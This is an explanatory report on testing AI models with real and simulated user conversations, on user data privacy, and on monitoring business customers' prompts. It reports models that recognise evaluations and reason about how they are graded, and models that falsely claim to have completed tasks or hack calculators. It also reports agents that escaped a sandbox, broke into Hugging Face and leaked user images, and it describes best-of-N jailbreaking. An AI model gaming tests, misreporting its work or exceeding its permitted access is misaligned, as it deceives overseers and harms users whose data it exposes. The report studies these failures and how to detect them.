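Williams and colleagues studied whether GPT-5.2 could tell when it was being tested. They had a separate copy of the model read each conversation and judge whether it was real or a test. They also used monitors to search GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others oversee or grade it.

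| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the score) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
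| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The simulation closely resembled real use, but GPT-5.2 recognized the ordinary tests almost every time, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model's abilities or wanting help with schoolwork. A comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors also make models suspicious, and that this explains why the rates are slightly lower in simulation than in real traffic.

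These results support testing on real conversations, but not necessarily on a random sample of them. The comparison did not include Challenging Prompts, which also come from real chats, and OpenAI says that tests built from production traffic do not share the problem. GPT-5.2 also continued its own conversations in the experiment, whereas an unreleased model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. It might recognize the test from a difference in style.

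### Testing coding agents on employees' work

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A single session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses.

The researchers used about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's own employees, because customers' sessions were not part of the study, and chose ones for which they had a complete copy of the code. They gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared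 with 11.6% when the imitating model lacked this extra help.

When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions in this way, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the originals. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper does not compare this prediction with GPT-5.5's later behavior. The sessions came from employees of an AI company, working mostly on its own code and systems. Paying customers may give a coding agent different tasks and supervise it less expertly.

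### WildChat, a public substitute

Outside researchers cannot run Deployment Simulation on ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can use WildChat instead, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they explicitly agreed to the collection and release of anonymized transcripts. That is a much stricter form of consent than a training setting that is on by default.

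Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies for 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts based on these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private chats. If the real rate is 50 per 100,000, a forecast off by a factor of 1.75 would be about 29 or 88, and one off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 20 or 122. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

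Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either. Without that reasoning, the average error for misaligned behavior rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that the error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it about tripled, because a grader can rarely detect a model's uncertainty from a confident answer alone.

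Forecasts based on WildChat were least accurate for behavior connected with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in six such categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 that the same post gives for all eight misalignment categories. A perfect forecast has an error of 1, so errors of that size should raise the average far above 3.6. The two figures presumably use different kinds of average.

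This weakness is unsurprising because about two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. The real rates in this comparison also came from ChatGPT, so the study does not show how well WildChat would predict an actual coding agent's behavior.

The gap between 1.75 and 2.44 is not a reliable measure of what is lost by asking for explicit consent, because WildChat is also two to three years older, its users were talking to weaker models, and its conversations are short. A fair comparison would compare chats from people who explicitly opted in with other chats from the same product and the same weeks.

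Anyone can use a public collection of conversations to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appear in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll concede that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI models. They got almost the same ranking when they repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

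### Anthropic's use of invented scenarios and live trials

Anthropic relies more on invented situations. It tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 sessions in which another model probed it, using a list of about 2,100 largely handwritten scenarios. These scenarios do not follow the distribution of real use, which Anthropic lists as a blind spot. Anthropic starts some sessions from its employees' real work, but sparingly, because the test may then fit one situation too closely and because a transcript written by one model is unnatural for another.

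OpenAI's study measured the error introduced by testing a model on another model's transcripts. In the comparison of older and newer ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 continued dialogues that GPT-5.2 had begun, which caused errors of up to a factor of about 2.5. Errors of that size are tolerable when looking for large changes. They could be greater in long agent sessions, where one model's early decisions affect everything that follows.

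Anthropic also studied real conversations before it released Mythos 5.1. It gave the model to some users in a trial and used an automated tool to analyze about 20,000 conversations each from the Claude app and Claude Code. The tool graded the emotional tone of Claude's replies as part of a model welfare assessment and did not count misbehavior. Unlike OpenAI's simulation, a trial like this shows how people react to a new model, but it also exposes them to the model's faults. Measuring rare failures well would require a larger trial, since a behavior as common as GPT-5.4's calculator hacking would appear only about seven times in 20,000 replies. Anthropic does not say whether the trial included people who had refused to let their conversations be used for training.

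### People and businesses outside the test

The biggest limit of OpenAI's results is that the researchers forecast GPT-5.4's behavior from eligible chats and then checked the forecasts against other eligible chats, using the same filters. Even a perfect score would show only that one sample of these users predicts another. It wouldn't show whether the forecasts hold for businesses or for people who had opted out.

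The simulation predicted 281 cases per 100,000 in which the model would falsely claim to have completed a task, and the researchers found 259, an error of less than 10%. Suppose the filters removed half of OpenAI's traffic and the behavior was twice as common in that half. The overall rate would then be about 389 per 100,000, but the published error would be the same. The paper gives neither the share of traffic that the filters removed nor the rate of any behavior in it, so readers cannot tell how realistic this example is.

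There is some evidence that the mix of conversations affects how often models misbehave. Rates of misbehavior in the eligible traffic often varied more from week to week within a single release than from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so users' requests may not explain all of the variation. But if rates vary this much among similar users of the same product, they could well differ more between consumers' chats and companies' automated API requests.

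Changes in consent rules could also distort the forecasts. Williams and colleagues mention privacy updates as one reason the available conversations may stop matching real use. If many people who discuss their health with ChatGPT opted out of having their conversations used for training after a news story about privacy, the measured rate of bad replies about self-harm might fall even though the model had not changed. A company could mistake that for an improvement in safety.

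OpenAI could begin to measure the effect of its filters without anyone's permission. It excluded chats with attachments only because its software could not handle them, so once the software can, OpenAI can compare rates with and without those chats. A large difference would suggest that the other exclusions might also affect the results. OpenAI would need to ask opted-out users and business customers for a sample of their chats.

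King and colleagues want the law to require opt-in consent for training. If a single permission covers both training and safety testing, as OpenAI's did, this would also shrink the pool of chats available for tests and probably make it less typical. A company could avoid this by asking for the two permissions separately. Some people who refuse training might still allow testing on their conversations, particularly if the company deleted the copies afterwards. Others would refuse both, since testing also requires the company to store their words and have a grader read them.

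## A leak and lawsuits over ChatGPT users' data

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting websites. Agents are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. While working in OpenAI's research environment, these agents sent some of its training and evaluation data to outside services. OpenAI had found 53 instances involving users' images and said this was "not an appropriate use of this data", as Constantin reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (2026).

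OpenAI found the images while reviewing its agents' past activity. It began the review after disclosing in July that agents had escaped a restricted environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still describes that break-in as the most severe case the company has identified. *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* (Mills, 2026) calls the image leak the first publicly known example of OpenAI's agents mishandling user data.

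### What OpenAI disclosed about the images

The images came from users who had not opted out of training. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) says they "had agreed" to it. Both descriptions fit the same users because the ChatGPT setting that allows training, "Improve the model for everyone", is on until the user turns it off. OpenAI does not train on data from business, enterprise and API accounts unless an administrator opts in.

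The agents posted the images under unlisted links. These normally don't appear in a site's public galleries, but anyone with the address can open them. By 25 September the hosting companies had removed most of the images at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI was still trying to get the rest taken down.

OpenAI declined to tell Reuters whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated, or when the agents had posted them, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. It also did not say exactly which sites the agents had used (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*). The number of images is uncertain because many news outlets reported 53 images, but OpenAI wrote of 53 instances, and The Brussels Times points out that one user may have uploaded several pictures.

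The missing dates would show how long the images were online. OpenAI said the leaks happened before it added new safeguards, and The Brussels Times reports that the company strengthened its testing environment in August. If those are the same safeguards, at least several weeks passed between the last posting and the disclosure.

The count may rise. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI had found 53 instances "to date" and was working backward month by month from the Hugging Face break-in, a review it expected to take months. No later count of the images appears to have come out by early December. The same account reports that the vast majority of the data the agents sent out did not come from users. OpenAI did not say how many users' images were in its training data, so outsiders can't work out what share leaked.

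### What anonymization could and could not do

Before training, OpenAI removes account details from users' data. A version of its Privacy Filter, a tool for detecting personal information, then removes names, contact details and account numbers. That list does not include faces, and a photograph can also identify someone through a house, a uniform or a school badge. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that some personal details might survive the process and leak while a model was in use.

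OpenAI says it cannot link the leaked images back to user accounts. This protects users if someone steals the training data, but presumably it also prevents OpenAI from notifying the people affected. In principle, OpenAI could look for exact matches between the leaked files and images still stored in users' chats. That would mean deliberately undoing the anonymization, and it would fail if the user had deleted the original chat or OpenAI had altered the image.

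### Why permission to train exposed the images

In this case the agents passed on the actual images, whereas privacy warnings about AI training usually concern what a model may memorize and later repeat. Once a company accepts a picture for training, it makes another copy and puts it in systems where researchers run experiments, sometimes with unreleased models that behave unpredictably. This exposes the picture to risks that weren't present in the user's chat history.

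A user who had opted out before uploading a picture would have kept it out of the training data and so out of this leak. Those who left the setting on could not have known about this risk, since OpenAI itself did not foresee it. Opting out also has a downside for safety, because it removes chats that OpenAI could otherwise use in its safety tests on real ChatGPT conversations.

An opt-out is a crude protection, however, and most of the decisions that led to the leak were OpenAI's. The company put users' images where its agents could reach them and let those agents send data to outside websites. It could have prevented the leak by changing either arrangement, without removing any images from its training data. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about the Hugging Face break-in in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They think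 calling the agents "rogue" distracts investigators from how the company designed the environment and what its managers decided. They list inquiries by the FTC, a US Senate subcommittee and the attorneys general of several states, including California and Florida, though these concern the wider incident, not specifically the images.

Refusing to let a developer train on a business's data also does not stop the AI agents that the business uses from leaking it. Conrad Stosz of the research group Transluce told Axios that a business user could give an agent an instruction and access to sensitive information, and that the agent could then reveal some of it.

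### The lawsuit over outside contractors

Eleven days before OpenAI disclosed the leak, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. It relied on leaked internal documents and real prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal information. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes outside workers who review anonymized conversations to evaluate models. OpenAI acknowledged that some sensitive information may remain visible to them.

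AI companies have good reasons to use human reviewers. When OpenAI relied partly on users' ratings to train GPT-4o, the model began flattering users. Trained reviewers can mark down answers that are pleasing but bad, and they can catch mistakes that an automated grader misses. But a user may know that OpenAI trains on chats and still assume that only machines read them, and the label "Improve the model for everyone" doesn't mention human reviewers.

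In the same week as Cox's report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action, which needs a judge's approval to proceed on behalf of a much larger group. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were and that "strangers" at other companies review millions of chats without users' consent.

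OpenAI's defense in another case suggests how it might respond. A ChatGPT user in California accuses the company of wrongly disclosing her queries to Meta and Google. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the judge in August 2026 to dismiss the suit, arguing that she had consented to its terms of use and privacy policy, which tell users that it may disclose their prompts to third parties. Contractors are also third parties, so OpenAI could make much the same argument about them. A court might then have to decide whether users who accept a general clause about third parties have agreed to let a stranger read their chats.

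### The lawsuit over children's chats

A second proposed class action followed in October 2026 in a federal court in California. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* summarizes the complaint, which accuses OpenAI of taking sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and training its language models on that data.

King and colleagues had already inferred from OpenAI's policies that it appeared to train on teenagers' chats, but the plaintiffs will need evidence of what OpenAI did.

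Consent would be a weaker defense here than in a case brought by adults, since US law usually lets minors back out of contracts. But the plaintiffs would need to identify children's accounts and show that OpenAI trained on chats from them, which may be hard. If OpenAI cannot link its training data to accounts, as it says of the leaked images, it may be impossible to show that it used any individual child's chats. The plaintiffs might instead rely on OpenAI's general rules about which accounts were eligible for training.

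No formal answer from OpenAI and no ruling appears to have been reported in either case by early December 2026.

### How stored chats become evidence

Courts can also order a company to keep users' chats or hand them over in a dispute that doesn't involve those users. The New York Times, other news organizations and a group of authors are suing OpenAI, alleging that it trained its models on their work without permission. In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant material from the other, a process called discovery. ChatGPT's replies are relevant because they may show how often it reproduces news articles. Frequent reproduction could weaken OpenAI's claim of fair use, the US defense that allows some copying of copyrighted works without permission.

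In 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* reported that OpenAI was holding conversations from April to September 2025 in secure storage and had not given them to any party. It added that employees who had used personal ChatGPT accounts for work might have unknowingly made their employers' information subject to the order.

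The next dispute was over a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI told users that the Times was demanding "highly personal conversations" from people with no connection to the lawsuit. In a letter to Judge Ona Wang dated 12 November 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025), the company argued that in a lawsuit against Google, a court would not let the plaintiff search tens of millions of people's Gmail accounts without regard to whether the emails were relevant. OpenAI wanted to narrow the sample to relevant conversations before handing anything over.

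However, OpenAI itself had initially proposed the figure of 20 million, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026). Narrowing the sample first would have exposed fewer people but also limited what the plaintiffs could find. A keyword search can miss a ChatGPT reply that paraphrases an article, because the two may share few words. The plaintiffs would never see the conversations the search missed and could not estimate how many there were.

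In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge to the orders requiring it to produce all 20 million conversations in de-identified form. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* describes the safeguards the two sides had agreed on. OpenAI would remove identifying information, and only the Times' lawyers and expert analysts could see the logs. Lawyers told the outlet that there was almost no danger of anyone identifying the users in this case.

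The sample is a tiny fraction of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI stores, but it may include many people. If the total is 40 billion and the sample is random, each conversation has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being selected. Someone with 1,000 stored conversations would then have a 39% chance of having at least one in the sample.

The order covers far more material than the image leak, but a small group of people bound by a court order can do less damage with it than the public could. Opting out of training offers little protection against such orders, because a court can demand any relevant data a company has stored. Zero data retention protects conversations held after a company adopts it, because the provider keeps no copy to hand over. TechRepublic reports that companies were rushing to adopt it. It is mainly an option for businesses, so ordinary ChatGPT users have to rely on deleting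 their chats before a court orders OpenAI to keep them.

### Whether people trust chatbots less

There is little evidence on whether training on chats makes people trust a chatbot less or share less with it. The lawsuits show that a few people are angry enough to sue, and news reports about the leak show that journalists found it important, but we can't tell from either what other users did.

OpenAI could partly answer this by comparing how many people turned off the training setting in the weeks before and after 25 September. That would probably understate the loss of trust, since many people never open their settings. Some might instead stop mentioning their health or their marriage. The chats eligible for training would then be less typical of what people need help with, and OpenAI would find this harder to detect than an opt-out because it cannot count what people decided not to write.

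Researchers could measure this more directly with an experiment. They could recruit people to discuss a personal problem with a chatbot, tell a random half that the company will train on the conversation and the other half that it will not, and count how many in each group reveal something sensitive. Suppose 20% do so when they expect no training and 15% when they expect it. The study would need about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 in each group, the chance would be only about one in four, so finding no effect in a small study would be weak evidence that there is none.

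Asking people how they feel about companies training on their data would be cheaper, but their answers might not match their behavior. Someone may object in a survey and then upload a medical report that evening to find out what it means.

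## The dispute over keeping business customers' prompts for safety monitoring

Banks, hospitals and law firms often want zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider keeps no copy of their prompts and replies that a hacker could steal or a court could demand. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models so that it could look for misuse across many requests. Twelve weeks later it announced that customers would be able to store the data themselves.

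Zero-data-retention agreements have exceptions. Under its agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may store content to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI notes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material.

Regulated businesses have several reasons to want the term. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many firms must follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Before another company can hold this data, a firm may have to notify its own customers, change contracts and arrange audits.

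The law does not always require zero retention, though. Willing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and European data protection law. This is too broad, at least for health care in the United States, where Anthropic sells services for medical data that do not need a zero-retention term. In many cases, the obstacle to retention may be a promise that a business customer has made to its own clients.

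### The 30-day rule

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5 is for approved partners. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 passes queries on some dangerous topics to a weaker model.

From that day, Anthropic required 30-day storage of all prompts and replies for both models, on every platform that offered them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned businesses that using the new models would void any zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. Businesses could keep zero retention only by using older Claude models. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their chats and kept them for up to five years if they allowed training.

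Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that no employee can read the stored data by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open conversations in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags potential harm, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* adds that the reviewers' tools prevent them from exporting or downloading the data.

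Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, and it keeps anything the law requires it to. A court order to preserve chats, like the one OpenAI received in 2025, could therefore override the 30-day limit.

Microsoft temporarily barred its employees from using Fable 5. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* reports that the company feared staff might enter customer data or corporate secrets, which a rival could then see during a safety investigation.

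The rule also left the public with less evidence about the model's abilities. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private questions, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. A private test loses its value if the questions get into a developer's training data, and the foundation would have had to rely on Anthropic's assurance that this would not happen.

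### Why Anthropic wanted to link requests

Anthropic argues that some attacks can't be detected from any single request. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Others are state espionage and data extortion, which can involve many ordinary-looking tasks spread across sessions and accounts. A system that discards each request after checking it can't compare it with later ones.

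There is some evidence that misuse can span sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent targeted about 50 organizations, delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The case does not show whether keeping business customers' prompts for 30 days would have exposed the attack any sooner.

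Some invented numbers show how linking an account's requests can help. Suppose a provider has a million business accounts, attackers control 100 of them, and the provider watches for three kinds of suspicious question. Each kind is asked in a given month by 2% of ordinary accounts and 80% of the attackers' accounts. If the provider flags every account that asks the first kind, it catches 80 of the attackers' accounts but also flags about 20,000 harmless ones, too many to investigate. If it flags only accounts that ask all three kinds, and the kinds occur independently, it catches about 51 of the attackers' accounts and flags about eight harmless ones.

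In practice these questions would not be independent, because people who defend networks ask all of them. Suppose 10,000 of the harmless accounts belong to security teams, each with a 50% chance of asking any one kind of question. About 1,250 of those teams would ask all three kinds, and attackers would make up only 4% of the flagged accounts. Someone who can read the conversations, or who knows the account's owner, then has to separate the attackers from the defenders, and the dispute is partly about who does that reading.

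Anthropic denied that it wanted the data for training, writing that it had "never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". Outsiders cannot check this directly, but Anthropic's later decision to build a system in which customers keep their prompts supports it. A company that secretly wanted the prompts for training would have little reason to build such a system.

### OpenAI's proposal

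On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across related requests while letting customers keep zero data retention. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that checking one request at a time is not enough. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may indicate a cyberattack.

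OpenAI also wants to catch agents that go beyond their instructions, for example by continuing to act after someone tells them to stop. In such cases neither the user nor the customer intends harm, so the customer has good reason to want the alert.

In OpenAI's design, automated systems examine content that the customer stores, or that OpenAI stores under encryption keys that only the customer holds. If these systems find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the activity, but none of the content, and uses this information to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert, investigates it with its own records, and can send OpenAI some of the content, for instance to appeal a decision.

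In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues that Anthropic at that point wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the investigation to the customer. Gogia also points out that no system can detect behavior over time unless it retains some information. OpenAI's approach therefore still needs a stored record of some kind.

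### Anthropic's new system and what customers have received

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer's staff for review.

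Anthropic was not ready to deliver the system, so in the meantime it offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1, and later on Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this arrangement to the customers' own internal business applications, though some products built on Claude may extend it to their business users. Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement. The Mythos models are not covered, although the headline of Willing's article includes them.

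Anthropic opened the new system to eligible customers as a public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could now keep prompts and replies on their own servers. According to Pogorelec, the system works when customers buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Anthropic had also promised support for Microsoft's cloud but had not yet added it.

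OpenAI appears to have delivered less. It said in August that it was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers, which included Microsoft and Databricks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. It planned to begin a rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By early December, it appeared to have neither published the paper nor announced a rollout.

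### How the designs differ

The table compares Anthropic's June rule, which remains the default for its Fable and Mythos models, with the two newer designs.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google for customers of their own Claude services | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
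| Who holds the keys | The provider, though eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers | No prompts or replies | The category and severity of an alert |
| Who investigates an alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer, while OpenAI decides whether to act against the account |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Public beta | No public release announced |

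The protections in the middle column apply only if the customer chooses them. Anthropic offers customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review as separate options, so its reviewers may still read flagged conversations from a business that chooses only customer storage. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store and move the data.

When Anthropic's system finds a possible threat, it creates what the company calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team can load the Safety Case into its existing software for tracking security alerts, then look up the conversations in its own storage.

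Customers are often better placed than an AI company to judge an alert. A bank knows which of its employees test its security, so it can dismiss a false alarm that an outsider might not recognize. It also wants to find stolen credentials and out-of-control AI agents quickly, since it would probably be the victim.

The arrangement is weaker if someone senior at the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the suspect's own organization investigates. OpenAI's design partly addresses this by giving OpenAI a signal it can act on. Anthropic says its enforcement systems still apply to customers with interim zero retention, but when it announced the new system, it did not say which alerts, if any, reach Anthropic as well as the customer.

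The two companies also don't make clear how well they can connect activity at different customers. Anthropic originally argued for storing data so that it could link requests "across time and accounts". Under the new system, each customer's data is stored in a separate cloud account. When a business uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data never leaves that provider's environment. This helps confidentiality, but if the systems can compare only accounts within one customer company, Anthropic has given up some of the monitoring ability it said it needed.

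Anthropic also promises not to use the content to train models or classifiers. In June, Forrester reported a looser promise that the retained data would not be used to train new Claude models or for any purpose other than safety, which could have allowed Anthropic to train safety classifiers on it. Under the stricter promise, if Anthropic's detector misses an attack in one of these accounts, the company cannot use that attack to improve the detector unless the customer chooses to share it. In contrast, Anthropic can use flagged chats from consumer accounts to train its safety systems.

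### What "zero retention" means if a copy exists

Anthropic claims that the new system gives customers the same privacy as zero data retention, which is a fair description of what Anthropic itself will hold. But *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) distinguishes between where a mandatory copy is stored and whether one exists. Zero data retention didn't require anyone to keep prompts, while the new system requires the customer to keep a record that hackers can target and an opponent in a lawsuit can request.

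Many regulated firms already keep records of their employees' work, so they may not mind keeping another set under their own control. A small software company that chose zero retention to hold as little sensitive data as possible has more reason to object. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* also notes that neither company had said whether someone suing it could obtain logs from a customer's servers.

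The same article also distinguishes between what a company's employees can see and what its systems can see. Software has to decrypt encrypted conversations at some point to search them for misuse. Customers therefore have to trust that the software reports only what the provider says it reports, and that a later update will not make it report more.

Technical methods can reduce this need for trust. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of a machine that even the machine's operator cannot read. It can be combined with remote attestation, in which the hardware proves which program it is running, so a customer could check that the program reading its data is one that it, or an auditor it trusts, has inspected. Tetali lists appeals, security incidents and software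 updates among the remaining difficulties. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether Private Safety Processing uses these techniques, and as of late August neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

### The missing evidence on detection

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how much misuse it caught or missed under any of these arrangements. Anthropic says it has seen "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse, ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, but gives no numbers in its announcement. In its help pages, it explains why it needs to compare requests over time, but not why the period should be 30 days rather than seven or 90.

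Anthropic does publish counts for another kind of abuse. For January to June 2026, it lists 12,614 reports of child sexual abuse material found by comparing files with known material, 2,018 found by a classifier, and 193 reports of related offenses such as grooming. These figures do not help settle the dispute, because 85% of the reports came from matching individual files, which does not require a month of stored conversations. But they show that a company can publish totals without exposing any customer's data.

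Anthropic could test its argument on data it already has permission to analyze. It could run two checks on the same month of stored traffic, one that examines each request separately and one that links requests, and have its reviewers check the flags. The number of confirmed attacks that only the linked check found would measure the benefit of storage. Repeating the test with 7-day and 14-day windows would show whether the company needs the full 30 days.

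This would still leave out attacks that both checks missed. Testers could estimate how many by staging a known number of attacks and counting how many each check found. If the separate check found 90 out of 100 and the linked one found 92, it would be hard to justify storing every customer's prompts. If they found 40 and 85, customers who want zero retention would be asking for a much larger reduction in safety. Either company could run this test, and OpenAI could also use staged attacks to show whether its narrow signal is enough to act on.

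Such tests would matter even more for business traffic, which OpenAI left out of its forecasts of GPT-5.4's behavior. A provider that neither tests on this traffic nor monitors it over time is unlikely to notice problems that occur mainly there.

### Commercial pressure and Anthropic's reversal

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the June rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", but it called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". OpenAI did not follow, and The Wall Street Journal interpreted OpenAI's preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web.

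Pressure from customers probably started Anthropic's change of course, though OpenAI's preview may have affected its timing. News of Anthropic's plan came out on 20 August, the day after the preview, but Anthropic had been working on the new design for longer than that. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a group representing the security chiefs of large US banks had spent months on it with the company. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

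How much business Anthropic lost is unknown. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* says that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, but doesn't give a number. Any later recovery in sales would be hard to attribute to the new policy, because on the same day Anthropic announced a 75% price cut for reusing material that Claude has already processed, which made long-running agents cheaper.

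The reversal does not show that the June rule was unnecessary. Customers objected to Anthropic holding their data, not to how well the monitoring worked, and Anthropic reports that they generally understood its security value. Their approval of the new system also does not show that it detects attacks as well as the old one. The many satisfied firms quoted in Anthropic's announcement praise their control over the data, and several of them helped design the system.

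The interim arrangement is the strongest sign that commercial pressure affected a safety decision. Anthropic had described linking requests over time as essential, yet from September it let some customers use Fable without storing their data. It could reply that it limited the risk by choosing the customers, keeping its real-time checks running and excluding Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. That is a reasonable defense against the concern that a customer might misuse the model, but it is less convincing for stolen credentials, which Anthropic had given as one of its reasons for storing data, because even a well-run bank can have its credentials stolen. And if Anthropic finds few attacks spread over many requests among these customers, nobody will know whether few took place or it was unable to detect them.

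## Apple's models without users' private data

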